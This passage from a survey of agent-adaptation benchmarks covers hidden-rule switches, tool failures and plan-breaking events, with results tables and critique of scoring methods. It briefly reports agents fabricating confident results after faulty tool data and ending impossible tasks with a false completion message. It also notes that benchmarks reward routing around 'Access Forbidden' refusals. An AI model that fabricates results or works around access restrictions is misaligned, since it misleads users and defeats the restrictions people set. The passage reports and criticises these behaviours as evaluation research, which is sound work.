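The main measure, calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for near misses. Each choice earns between 0, for the worst action, and 1, for the best. In the example above, keeping the schedule earns about 0.45 and overtime 0.04. If $\bar{p}$ is the agent's average credit and $\bar{b}$ is the average credit for choosing at random, then

$$\text{CA} = \frac{\bar{p} - \bar{b}}{1 - \bar{b}}$$

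so random choices score 0% on average and perfect ones 100%. The table shows results from 256 episodes per model. The "no change" runs keep the first rule throughout.

| Model | With the change | No change | Different probes per episode, with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | not run | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 62.5% | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 67.6% | 113 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 50.6% | 42 |
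| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 41.1% | 23 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 22.8% | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 12.4% | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 8.7% | 5 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scores five points higher than GPT-6 Sol when the rule stays the same and nine points lower when it changes.

In the first batch after the change, accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points among the six models that had been clearly above chance. They then recovered part of the loss, but in the last two batches each was still 6.9 to 19.2 points below its own level before the change. Lack of time does not obviously explain the remaining gap, because the agents had five to seven batches after the change, about as many as they had needed to learn the first rule, and the family and one of the three factors had stayed the same.

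Removing the change raised accuracy over the whole episode by an average of 6.2 points across six of the seven models run both ways, or 5.3 points across all seven. The gain is much smaller than the 26.9-point fall because it includes the batches before the change, when there was nothing to adapt to, and covers a slightly different set of models, including Llama-3.1-8B, which had almost no accuracy to lose. GPT-6 Sol gained only 0.6 points, although its accuracy also dropped when the rule changed.

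It seems that the agents could often use good evidence but were poor at collecting it, and that this was a bigger problem than the rule change. When the harness left finished cases in the history, accuracy for the same six models rose by 9.4 points on average, even though the rule still changed. Forcing agents to probe before every batch lowered accuracy by 2.0 points. But with the finished cases visible, Qwen3.8-27B made fewer than half as many probes and scored 3.9 points lower, perhaps because it relied on cases that followed the old rule.

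### A causal rule that switches after three successes

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test that psychologists use to study how children learn about causes. The agent has five objects and a detector that lights up when the right ones are on it. The agent has to say which objects matter and whether the detector needs all of them or any one. After the third successful activation, the rule changes without notice, for example from needing A and B together to needing C alone. The instructions describe both types of rule but don't mention that the rule can change.

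Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right answer in 96 of 110 episodes. In 12 of the 14 failures, it had activated the detector exactly three times. Alderete and colleagues argue that the model had no chance in these 12 episodes, because the third success triggered the switch and it then answered before seeing any evidence of the new rule. They exclude these episodes, along with those that ended before the switch, where the old answer was still right. On the remaining 81 episodes, Sonnet's accuracy is 97.5%.

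This problem can affect any test in which success triggers the change, but the filter is not quite right because it counts activations rather than observations. An agent that tried A and B again, saw the detector stay dark and gave up would also have exactly three activations, although it had seen evidence of the change. An agent with more than three has already found something that works under the new rule. The filtered score therefore probably leaves out some real failures to adapt.

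The researchers then made the new rule harder, so that the detector needed C, D and E together. They compared the bare model with two versions that had extra support in the harness. One followed a four-stage plan for testing objects and combinations. The other added a monitor, a smaller model (Claude Haiku 4.5) that checked for signs that a reliable rule had stopped working. When it found them, the harness notified the agent that it could now investigate a rule change. The table covers 50 episodes for each version.

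| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Correct, all episodes | Ended with exactly three activations | Correct, after more than three activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 70% | 14% | 73% |
| With the plan | 68% | 28% | 94% |
| With the plan and the monitor | 90% | 6% | 95% |

The plan made agents much better at working out the new rule, but it led more of them to trigger the switch and then stop. In all eight of its errors in the last column, the bare model named all five objects, so it had abandoned the old rule but hadn't isolated the new one.

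The 90% shouldn't count as evidence that Sonnet adapts to silent changes. The people who designed the change also built the monitor to look for it, so the monitor's message partly discloses the change. Alderete and colleagues work for a company, Amigo AI, and were testing their own scaffolding. They say they adopted the filtered measure only after an early run revealed the trap. The results cover a single model, and the scaffolding gave no reliable advantage when the detector was merely unreliable or when the order of the objects mattered.

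### A grid game whose dynamics shift

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's grid game also has a hidden rule to discover. The agent needs three keys, and certain tiles can produce one. If the agent has plenty of energy, touching such a tile yields a key half the time. If its energy is low and a hazard is next to the tile, the tile turns into a hazard. Otherwise it becomes empty. Hazards can also spread, in addition to the scheduled shifts and teleports.

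The table shows the share of games won, out of 50 for each model and grid size.

| Model | 6×6 grid | 8×8 grid | 10×10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

These figures don't measure adaptation, because there are no matching games with the changes switched off. An agent could lose because of the shifts, the hidden tile rule, the noisy view of the grid or the long route to the door. With 50 games, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven points, so the three leaders on the smallest grid are statistically indistinguishable.

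Pezeshkpour and Hruschka turned off all the difficulties and reintroduced them one at a time, but they ran only five games per setting, so one game changes the win rate by 20 percentage points. GPT-5.2 won nearly all its games when the environment teleported it every ten steps. They suggest that teleporting helped it explore, which is possible, but five games are too few to establish this. The change may also have made the game easier, as the chest of materials did in the pogo-stick world.

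The instructions tell the agent that the world may change over time. Unlike the tests with scrambled commands or hidden decision rules, this one doesn't check what the agent had learned before a shift, so a failure afterwards doesn't mean the agent held on to outdated knowledge.

### Control against artificiality

When an environment is new to the agent, a tester can know exactly what the agent had the chance to learn, and sometimes how many actions the best possible recovery would have taken. A live website has no equivalent to the 4.25-action benchmark for the scrambled commands. The answers also can't be in the agent's training data, and software can generate an almost unlimited number of new episodes.

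But learning the environment is itself hard, which can obscure how well agents adapt. Only three of the 15 models completed every episode with scrambled names, and in the decision-making test the weakest models' performance barely dropped after the change because they had learned so little before it. Both benchmarks record enough data to exclude agents that never learned the first version, as Ye did with the tool groups.

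Another objection is that real changes differ from those in the test. Toh and colleagues call their meaningless names a "worst-case scenario" and acknowledge that real interfaces more often have misleading or incomplete names. Meaningless names may not make the test harder in every respect, because an agent has no reason to believe that `fn_b` still reads files, whereas the name `read_file` suggests that the command does. Software updates also rarely shuffle functions around a closed loop, so an agent's failure to trace one is weak evidence about how it would handle an update.

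The changes in *AdaExploreBench* are closer to ordinary work. Three people rated 40 of its episodes on a five-point scale. The scenarios averaged 4.95 for plausibility, the swapped factors 4.56 and the reversed directions 4.09. The environment is still very simple, with eight numbers and four types of rule that the agent knows in advance. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* counts this kind of simplicity as a serious limitation of earlier tests with hidden rules. *AdaExploreBench* defends its simplified setting on the grounds that agents already struggle in it. That is a fair defence of the test's difficulty, but a simplified environment also lacks help that agents have in practice, such as documentation, version numbers and informative error messages.

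Toh and colleagues used ordinary function names only in tasks where nothing changed, so their results don't show how much the artificial names matter. They could test this by also reassigning functions under ordinary names, so that `read_file` suddenly listed a folder, and comparing the loss with the nine-point loss under scrambled names. A larger loss would mean that familiar names make agents slower to give up what they know.

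## Events that break a plan already under way

An agent can keep the same plan when a scrambled command changes its function. It still has to find, read, decode and decrypt the file, and only the codes differ. Other researchers want to test a larger revision, where an event makes the rest of the plan wrong and the agent has to make a new plan from its current situation or tell the user that no plan will work. Hui and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks with changing environments mostly measure how quickly an agent reacts, and don't test whether it can abandon a failed plan and make another.

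### A trigger inside the task

In *STT-Arena*, the change point is the first step at which the state $s$ and the current time and place $x$ meet a trigger's condition $c$. The trigger's effect $e$ then applies:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : c(s_t, x_t) = 1\,\}, \qquad s_{t^*} \leftarrow e(s_{t^*})$$

The design rules put the trigger inside a read-only tool, so the agent normally sees the changed facts in the reply to that same call, and nothing labels them as new.

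The language model Qwen-3.5-397B wrote the tasks from user requests in three existing datasets. For each request, it built a small working simulation and a story with the user's goal, the steps that would reach it if nothing changed, the trigger, and the steps needed to recover. A planning agent then wrote out the calls for the undisturbed task, and a checking agent examined what happened when they ran. The trigger had to fire at the intended point, change what it was supposed to, and stop the original plan from reaching the goal.

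None of these checks shows that the recovery route works. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, keep an altered task only if a revised solution passes and a strong model solves it at least once. Three people reviewed the finished *STT-Arena* tasks for consistency, but reading a task catches fewer faults than solving it. In an example the paper gives from the construction process, the user wants insulin to reach a clinic before 8:00, but the clinic opens at 8:00 and the checklist accepts any delivery before 10:00. The reviewers may have removed faults like this from the final set, but faulty tasks could still explain some of the low scores below.

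### From the first plan to the revised purchase

Hui and colleagues describe their cheapest-flight example only in outline, so the prices and the exact trigger below are invented.

The agent searches and finds flight A at 180 euros, B at 205 and C at 230. It plans to open A's fare details, buy A and report back. When the agent has seen the search results and asks for A's details, the trigger raises A's price to 260 and lowers C's to 195. The reply shows A at 260.

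An agent that follows its original plan buys A. The booking tool confirms the purchase, so the agent sees no sign of a mistake, but it has bought the most expensive ticket. A more careful agent sees that A now costs 260 and switches to B, the second choice on its old list. It still fails, because C is now cheaper at 195. To succeed, the agent has to treat the whole list as out of date, search again, buy C, and check that the booking is for C at 195.

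### The scores

*STT-Arena* has 227 tasks covering nine types of conflict. The last column gives the paper's description of how models did on each type compared with the other types.

| Cause | Conflict | Example | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Window expiry | A hotel booking times out during planning | high |
| Time | Priority reorder | A flight moves earlier and breaks the transfers | low |
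| Time | Quota reset | Promotional tickets expire at midnight | – |
| Place | Site mismatch | A reserved vehicle moves to another depot | high |
| Place | Dependency block | A warehouse lockdown halts later deliveries | – |
| Place | Route restriction | New customs rules close a border route | low |
| Both | Resource shift | Peak demand draws cars away from homes | high |
| Both | Failure cascade | A hub outage disrupts regional stock | low |
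| Both | Handoff failure | A medical sample misses its window | low |

The insulin example is labeled "priority reorder", although the change is a clinic closing early, so the boundaries between the types are loose.

For tasks that can be completed, small programs compare the final state with a checklist. For the 30 impossible tasks, a language model reads the transcript and judges whether the agent recognised the problem and told the user. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed, averaged over three runs, for five of the models tested.

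| Model | Easy (71) | Medium (67) | Hard (59) | Impossible (30) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.8 | 31.3 | 23.7 | 52.2 | 35.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9 | 29.9 | 24.3 | 52.2 | 34.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.6 | 30.4 | 21.5 | 52.2 | 33.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.6 | 27.9 | 15.8 | 63.3 | 32.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 19.7 | 13.4 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 12.92 |

Claude's 35.39% was the best score. It doesn't measure an adaptation gap, because an agent can also fail these tasks for reasons unrelated to the change. Hui and colleagues therefore also tested four models on versions of the tasks with the triggers removed. All four did better on these unchanging versions, and their ranking changed substantially. This supports the claim that fixed tests are a poor guide to how well agents replan, but the comparison is looser than Singh and colleagues' matched pairs. The unchanging versions need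 a different checklist, and a disrupted task usually takes more steps, which gives an agent more chances to make a mistake even if it replans well.

Repeated attempts helped, but the best of the three models tested still failed more than half of the tasks on all eight attempts, so doubt remains about whether some tasks are faulty. Another model plays the user and answers the agent's questions. When Hui and colleagues removed this user, every model tested scored lower, so part of the score measures how well an agent uses help.

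### How the agents failed

Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found three recurring mistakes, though they give no counts. One is acting on outdated information, like buying flight A after its price has gone up. They illustrate it with a farm task in which the agent must start irrigating a field at 7:00. The agent looks up a schedule under a guessed name, learns that none exists, and tries more than 20 other names instead of creating one. The transcript doesn't show that a schedule ever existed, so the agent's belief seems to have been wrong from the start rather than out of date.

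Agents also misdiagnose why a plan has failed. In one case the agent is booking a trip from Shanghai to Paris through Amsterdam when a new rule requires a transit visa. The booking tool rejects the passenger as ineligible for the route. The agent retypes the passenger and flight numbers in other formats, then blames a temporary seat problem, and finally tries Frankfurt, where the same rule applies. It knows from the first rejection that something is wrong, but it never identifies the visa rule as the cause.

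The remaining mistake is stopping without verifying the result. A clinic needs 500 doses of vaccine, and the warehouse that holds them loses its cooling. The agent finds 320 doses at a second warehouse, sends them, and declares the task complete, although a third warehouse has 200 more. Every message in this case is true, unlike the forged confirmations in Yin and colleagues' websites, but the agent mistakes a successful dispatch for delivery of all 500 doses.

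### Tasks with no way out

In impossible tasks, the simulated user insists on the original request so that the agent cannot negotiate an alternative. In the other tasks, the user accepts reasonable alternatives.

Claude Opus 4.6 passed 52% of the 30 impossible tasks but only 32.8% of the 197 that should be solvable, so including the impossible tasks raises its average. It passed 42% of the easy tasks. An agent that always explained that the task couldn't be done would pass about 30 of the 227 tasks, or 13.2%, slightly more than GPT-5.4-mini. A small model that Hui and colleagues trained on such tasks had the highest score on the impossible ones, 64%, but solved only about 21% of the rest. With just 30 impossible tasks, the difference between 52% and 63% could easily be chance.

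The instructions may also have made the models fail some tasks they would otherwise have passed. Every turn must contain a tool call, except the last message, which must be "Task Completed". An agent that finds the task impossible therefore has to tell the user through a chat tool and then end the run with "Task Completed", which is false.

*Bench2Robust* (2026) makes a task impossible by blocking, for the whole episode, every tool that could lead to the goal, and the right response is to escalate. Other calls also fail at random, but never more than twice in a row for the same tool, which distinguishes a permanent block from random failures.

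### When a tool fails, openly or not

A plan can also break because one of its tools stops working. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark that classifies tool failures by whether the tool reports an error and whether the failure lasts. An explicit failure returns an error message, such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable". An implicit failure returns an answer in the right format with the wrong content, such as a negative number of items in stock. Either kind can be temporary, in which case repeating the call works, or lasting, in which case the agent has to find another route or stop.

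The benchmark has 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks, each of which runs once without a failure and once with each of the four combinations. The tasks differ in how many routes they offer:

- a single chain of five to seven calls, with no alternative;
- a chain in which one step has a substitute, for example one tool that gives a share price in euros, or two that fetch it in dollars and convert it;
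- a chain in which one series of calls can replace another;
- a longer task, averaging 11 calls, that combines several such choices and has six valid routes on average.

When several tools are interchangeable, the software breaks whichever one the agent calls first and leaves the others working. The agent therefore can't avoid the failure by happening to choose a substitute, as it can in tests that break one fixed tool.

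Zhu and colleagues report the success rate, and also the recovery rate, which is the share of runs that dealt with the failure among those that met it. A third measure is the cost of recovery. If the shortest possible recovery takes $c^*$ calls and the agent takes $c$, the cost is

$$C = 1 - \frac{c^*}{\max(c, c^*)}$$

for a successful run, and 1 for a failed one. An agent that needs 10 calls where 4 would do has a cost of 0.6. Runs that never reach the failure enter the average as zero, however, so an agent that often breaks down early looks cheaper than it is.

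The table shows success rates in per cent for four of the nine models. In each pair, the first number is for the standard instructions and the second is for instructions that warn of tool failures and advise the agent to check whether data make sense.

| Model | No failure | Error, temporary | Error, lasting | Wrong answer, temporary | Wrong answer, lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 → 75.5 | 27.0 → 39.5 | 5.8 → 27.8 | 6.0 → 25.3 |
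| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 → 65.3 | 30.0 → 42.5 | 6.8 → 43.3 | 9.0 → 34.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 36.5 → 44.3 | 22.8 → 25.3 | 9.5 → 9.3 | 7.3 → 9.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 42.3 → 48.8 | 18.8 → 24.0 | 3.3 → 9.5 | 2.3 → 6.0 |

Models recovered from wrong answers far less often than from error messages. Even with the warning, the average recovery rate across all nine models was 81% for temporary errors and 28% for temporary wrong answers. For lasting failures, it was 38% for errors and 18% for wrong answers. Averaged over temporary and lasting failures, the difference was 37 percentage points.

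The warning changes the agent's instructions as well as its alertness. The standard instructions tell it to complete every part of the task, while the new ones tell it to stop and report if no tool can do a required step. On the single-chain tasks, stopping is the only correct response to a lasting failure, so some of the gain there may come from permission to stop.

Zhu and colleagues also compared six open-weight models. A tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.9 more points of success on undisturbed tasks but only 4.9 more points of recovery. They conclude that scaling alone won't solve the problem. Six models are weak evidence for that, since they come from several developers and differ in training as well as size.

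The wrong answers in ToolMaze break a law of physics, contradict themselves or leave out a required field, so an attentive reader could reject them without a second source. The warehouse tool's answer of 20 instead of 240 would be harder to spot because it would pass all of these checks.

An agent can also be too distrustful. In *ToolFailBench* (2026), 750 of 1,000 tasks contain a tool result that contradicts what the model probably remembers from training, and the correct answer is the one that uses the tool result. An agent that rejected every surprising result might do well on ToolMaze's wrong answers but would fail these tasks. ToolMaze needs true but surprising results to detect such an agent.

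### A failure on the first call

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) intercepts the model's first tool call and returns one of six errors: a timeout, a rate limit, a refused login, a server error, garbled data, or a message that a parameter is no longer valid. The model then gets one more turn, and repeating the correct call earns full credit. Every model meets the error at the same step, so the error's position can't explain differences between models.

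The benchmark has 199 short tasks and 22 kinds of disturbance, most of which alter the request or the tool descriptions rather than the run itself. Across 21 models, nearly all of them small, typing errors and rephrasing lowered accuracy by less than 5%, and the six runtime errors by roughly 30%. The designers link every disturbance to a reported software fault or a published study, which makes this one of the better-grounded lists of disturbances.

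But the test has little to do with replanning. A one-call task has hardly any plan to break, and the scoring treats all six errors as temporary. After a refused login, it would be sensible to ask the user for new credentials, but only retrying the call counts. Zhou and colleagues also trained a model on altered requests and tool descriptions, without runtime errors, and this training closed about 27% of the gap on those errors. They suggest that the model had become more persistent in retrying, which fits the idea that the test mostly measures persistence.

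Other tests allow a wider range of responses. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) also returns outdated or corrupted evidence after the first call and scores what the model decides next. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) uses simulated environments where testers can directly inspect the agent's effect on the world, so an agent that takes an unexpected route can still be counted as successful.

### Does an error message make noticing trivial?

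One objection to many of these tests is that an error message alerts the agent to the change and often names the cause. "Tool Permanently Removed" even implies that repeating the call is pointless. On this view, the tests measure recovery, and a high score shows little about whether an agent would notice a silent change like the one in the warehouse.

Defenders can reply that agents fail at recovery. In *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), randomly rejecting 10% of tool calls noticeably lowered performance at every difficulty level. The agent with the visa problem misread a clear rejection. In ToolMaze, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 77% to 27% when a tool returned a lasting error, and the warning raised it only to 39.5%.

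The ToolMaze results suggest that each side is right about a different kind of failure. An agent can recover from a temporary failure by repeating one call. With the warning, Claude did almost as well after a temporary error (75.5%) as with no failure, so it could recover when it knew it had to. After a temporary wrong answer, which needed the same fix, it scored only 27.8%, so most of that loss must come from not recognising the problem. For lasting failures, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the warning scored 71.3% with no failure, 42.5% after an error and 34.0% after a wrong answer. The visible failure lowered its score by 28.8 points, and hiding the failure lowered it by only another 8.5.

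*Beyond Function Calling* (2026) introduces ToolBench-X, which adds faults to tasks that remain solvable. The paper attributes agents' failures more to weak awareness of anomalies and ineffective recovery than to how many calls they make or how large their budget is. This fits poorly with the large gains from higher reasoning effort that Singh and colleagues and Toh and colleagues found, though the changes they tested were not tool faults.

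A harder problem is that these tests nearly always reward agents for working around an obstacle. ToolMaze's list of lasting errors includes "Access Forbidden", "Account Suspended" and "Unavailable For Legal Reasons", and if another tool can do the same job, the agent passes by switching to it. Switching is the right response to a broken service, but after a refusal it may be what the person who set the restriction wanted to prevent. Both cases count equally toward the success rate.

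## Telling a failure to notice from a failure to recover

In ToolMaze, an agent fails the task if it accepts a wrong answer, or if it rejects the answer but never finds another way to complete the task. Better error detection would help with the first kind of failure but do little for the second.

A success rate can't show which fault an agent has, because it combines three probabilities. Let $n$ be the probability that the agent notices the change, $r$ the probability that it succeeds after noticing, and $b$ the probability that it succeeds without noticing. Then

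$$P_{\text{changed}} = n\,r + (1-n)\,b$$

An agent either notices the change during a run or doesn't, so for any agent and any test, the success rate depends on three quantities: how often the agent notices, how often it succeeds when it notices, and how often it succeeds when it doesn't. If a benchmark reports only the success rate, readers can't work out these three quantities.

Suppose for now that $b$ is zero, so an agent that misses the change always fails. An observant agent notices 90% of changes and recovers from half of those. A resourceful agent notices only half of them but recovers from 90% of the ones it notices. Both succeed on 45% of changed tasks, and if they do equally well on clean runs, they also have the same adaptation gap. If a perfect alarm alerted both agents to every change, $n$ would rise to 1 and the success rate would equal $r$. The observant agent would then succeed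 on 50% of changed tasks, a gain of 5 points, and the resourceful agent on 90%, a gain of 45 points.

To tell whether an agent failed to notice a change or failed to recover from it, researchers have told agents what changed, labelled events in transcripts, and asked agents to describe the environment before and after the change.

### Telling the agent what changed

Singh and colleagues ran their altered terminal tasks a second time in a disclosed condition. GPT-5.5 wrote a note of two to six sentences for the end of each task's instructions. The note had to say which component was non-standard and how it behaved, without hinting at a fix. The altered environment and the grader stayed the same. The disclosure gain is the improvement that the note brings, and the recovery fraction is that gain as a share of the adaptation gap:

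$$\Delta_{\text{disc}} = P_{\text{disclosed}} - P_{\text{changed}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\Delta_{\text{disc}}}{\Delta_{\text{adapt}}}$$

"Recovery" here means regaining lost percentage points, not an agent recovering during a run. On the Endless Terminals tasks, the recovery fraction averaged 71.7% across the seven models and ranged from 59.2% to 82.1%. The notes closed roughly 22 points of the average 30.7-point adaptation gap.

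Singh and colleagues say that the disclosed condition measures how much of the gap is recoverable when the agent knows the changed condition, and that it doesn't measure adaptation itself. They don't claim that failing to notice the change accounts for about 72% of the gap and failing to recover accounts for the other 28%.

One reason for caution is that the note can raise the success rate of an agent that would have noticed the problem anyway, because it saves turns. The note arrives before the agent has done anything, so in the `nohup` task an agent that has read it can start the server another way at once. Without the note, even an agent that spots the problem immediately has spent one of its 32 turns on a failed launch and perhaps several more on reading the log.

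The note also explains what is wrong, so it can help an agent that has already noticed a problem. In the log-counting task, one run of GPT-5.5 treated the zero counts as suspicious but never worked out that the files used a different text encoding, and it failed. Describing the change in a case like this nearly gives the agent the fix, so a note stating that the logs were in UTF-16 would probably have let the run succeed. That success would have added to the disclosure gain even though noticing was not the problem.

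*Outcome Monitors* (2026) provides similar evidence from a different kind of notice. A program outside the agent watches for silent tool failures. When a result violates a property it should have, the program identifies the property and lists tools that could help, and the agent decides what to do. These notices raised completion rates in matched runs on ToolMaze tasks, but control experiments found that the gain came from the list of tools, not the specific description of the fault. A notice can help an agent by suggesting a next step, even if the agent learns little about what went wrong. Singh and colleagues' notes avoid the most obvious version of this problem because they leave out suggestions.

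The 28% that disclosure doesn't restore also has more than one possible cause. Some of it comes from agents failing to act on a change they know about, but an altered task can take more work than the original, which would lower the score of even an agent that handled the change perfectly.

### Labelling the stages in a transcript

Singh and colleagues also had a model based on GPT-5.5 read each run on the altered Endless Terminals tasks and mark how far the agent got:

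- **Observed:** the output contains evidence of the change, such as an error or an unexpected file.
- **Recognised:** the agent treats that evidence as unexpected or inconsistent with its assumptions.
- **Diagnosed:** the agent identifies the changed condition well enough to explain the problem and guide a response.
- **Revised:** a changed strategy gets past the obstacle, even if the task is not yet finished.
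- **Solved:** the agent completes the original task by legitimate means.

Recognition is the closest of these to noticing. The table compares two models that reached it almost equally often.

| Model | Recognised | Diagnosed | Revised | Passed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.6% | 78.5% | 77.5% | 74.5% |
| Grok-4.20 | 80.0% | 55.3% | 47.1% | 35.5% |

If $b$ is close to zero, $r$ is roughly the pass rate divided by the recognition rate, which gives 0.92 for GPT-5.5 and 0.44 for Grok-4.20. On these figures, the 39-point difference between the two models' pass rates comes almost entirely from what happened after they noticed the change. Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach in 40.7% of its runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5.

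The labels also offer a check on the disclosure method. If disclosure did nothing except raise $n$ to 1, the disclosed success rate would equal $r$, and dividing the changed success rate by the disclosed one would give $n$. Applying the published range of recovery fractions to each model's adaptation gap gives a disclosed success rate of 88% to 93% for GPT-5.5 and 57% to 65% for Grok-4.20, which implies that $n$ is 80% to 85% for GPT-5.5 and 54% to 62% for Grok-4.20. The range for Grok-4.20 is about 20 points below the rate at which the model recognised the change, but it includes the 55.3% rate at which the model diagnosed the change. GPT-5.5's recognition and diagnosis rates are too close together for this comparison to distinguish them. The arithmetic is rough and covers only two models, but it suggests that disclosure mostly makes up for failures to work out what changed, and that the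 recovery fraction overstates how often agents fail to notice.

GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 ran without reasoning, so the difference between them may reflect how much each model reasoned rather than a lasting difference in ability. The "revised" label also requires the new strategy to work, so an agent that tried four alternatives without success would not count as having revised. Grok-4.20's 47.1% therefore doesn't mean that it kept to its original plan in all the other runs.

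The judge's labels are also open to doubt. Along with the transcript, the judge receives a description of the change and the grader's result. It is instructed that neither can establish an intermediate stage, and that a passing grade alone doesn't show that the agent recognised anything. Even so, a judge given a passing result may read an ambiguous remark as recognition. GPT-5.5 also designed the changes and was one of the seven models under test, and Singh and colleagues describe no check of the labels against human readers.

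The judge may also miss an agent that notices a change without writing anything down, like a warehouse agent that silently orders the right quantities. The judge accepts only evidence visible in the agent's reasoning, commands and output, and it counts recognition only when the agent explicitly identifies the anomaly. A terse model could therefore appear less observant than a talkative one with the same ability, and the direction of this error could differ between models.

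### Seeing the evidence without using it

An agent can't notice evidence that it never meets. When GPT-5.5 built the login service and stopped without launching it, nothing in its output pointed to the faulty database setting. Singh and colleagues mark changes of this kind as requiring an explicit check, so that they can distinguish an agent that never uncovered the evidence from one that saw it and didn't respond. In the terms of the identity, $n$ is itself a product:

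$$n = P(\text{evidence appears}) \times P(\text{agent registers it} \mid \text{evidence appears})$$

The second factor can be low even when the evidence is plain. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, 2026) tested whether agents would use solutions left for them to find. On Terminal-Bench, agents found the solutions in 79% to 81% of runs but used them in only 37% to 50% of cases. In AppWorld, another benchmark, the documentation stated openly that one of the commands would hand over the full answer. Agents read this description in more than nine out of ten attempts, yet they ran the command in fewer than 7%. Engländer concludes that the agents lack curiosity about their environment. But an agent could also decline a ready-made solution because using it looks like cheating, and a transcript might not show which reason applied. The result is therefore better evidence that reading something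 and acting on it are separate steps than it is a measure of how often agents fail to register a change.

How often agents notice also depends heavily on what went wrong. According to *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs with a faulty tool, and gave a confident, made-up answer in 6% to 26% of them. The type of fault mattered more than the model. Tools that returned partial data led to fabrication in up to 38% of runs, but when tools refused outright, agents tended to report the failure honestly. According to the paper, fabrication starts when the agent first accepts the faulty data, before any retry. *Outcome Monitors* describes a production incident in which a system mistook a stored error page for real content and wrote a confident analysis of it. People reading the output were the first to catch 70% of that system's silent failures.

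An agent's report is a simple clue for telling the two kinds of failure apart. An agent that admits the data are unavailable has noticed the problem but failed to solve it. One that reports an invented result probably never noticed, though it could have noticed and invented an answer anyway.

Any measure of noticing also needs a baseline, since some agents report problems that don't exist. Singh and colleagues labelled only the altered runs, so their figures don't show how often the judge would find "recognition" where nothing had changed. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* provides such a baseline from 1,920 trials with six models. Agents reported nonexistent problems in 26.8% of cases. They responded as if something was wrong 91.3% of the time when a tool reported an error, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a wrong value in the correct format.

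Part of the 58.8% must therefore be luck. If an agent that misses a fault still complains at the false-alarm rate $f$, the observed rate is $h = n + (1-n)f$, which gives

$$n = \frac{h - f}{1 - f}$$

The corrected rates are 88% for reported errors and 44% for wrong values. The correction assumes that unfounded complaints are equally common with and without a fault, which may not be true. Even so, a raw rate just under 60% can mean noticing fewer than half of the faults.

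### Asking for the rule before and after

*AdaExploreBench* asks the agent directly what it believes. Just before the hidden rule changes, and again at the end of the episode, the agent reports which factors matter and whether each one calls for stronger or weaker action. The benchmark compares the two reports to work out which changes they imply, and never asks the agent whether anything has changed.

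Every change in the benchmark has three parts: one factor drops out, another comes in, and a third reverses direction. If the agent's reports imply $TP$ correct parts and $FP$ incorrect ones and miss $FN$, its change-recognition score for the episode is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

In the production-planning episode described earlier, GPT-6 Sol's reports got two parts right and none wrong, and missed only the reversal, for a recognition score of 0.8. The model still chose the wrong action right after the change, so a high recognition score doesn't guarantee good decisions.

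The table shows this score next to the share of episodes in which the two reports were identical. The last two columns give the number of distinct cases the agent probed per episode. A repeated case counts only once, so the figures with the change are lower than the totals given earlier.

| Model | Change recognition | Identical reports | Old cases probed again after the change | Distinct cases, with change | Distinct cases, no change |
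|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.7% | 12.1% | 10.3 | 78 | not run |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.6% | 21.9% | 7.0 | 92 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 44.5% | 29.4% | 16.0 | 97 | 85 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9% | 54.2% | 5.5 | 37 | 33 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8% | 29.6% | 1.0 | 7 | 7 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10.3% | 44.3% | 0.1 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 10.0% | 65.6% | 0.7 | 22 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3% | 33.3% | 0.2 | 5 | 5 |

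Across all models, the two reports were identical in 36.3% of the episodes where the agent completed both. An agent could give identical reports even after noticing the change, if it saw its payoffs collapse and concluded that the rule had changed, but couldn't find the new rule and repeated its old answer. Reports can also differ when the agent hasn't noticed the change. Llama-3.1-8B changed its report in two thirds of its episodes, but in 91% of all its episodes it identified neither the full replacement nor the reversal. Its reports seem to have varied largely by chance.

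The change recognition score also depends on how well the agent learned the first rule. Before the change, only 23.8% of reports named exactly the right three factors. An agent that never listed a factor can't get credit for dropping it, and one that had the old direction wrong can't get credit for spotting a reversal. This may partly explain why agents identified 33.5% of the replaced factors but only 10.8% of the reversals. The score therefore measures something closer to diagnosis than to noticing.

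### Does asking give the agent a hint?

Asking an agent about its environment can prompt it to look for changes, as reporting after every level probably did for the Angry Birds volunteers. *AdaExploreBench* limits this risk by asking about the current rule, keeping the reports out of the agent's later history, and collecting the final report after the last decision.

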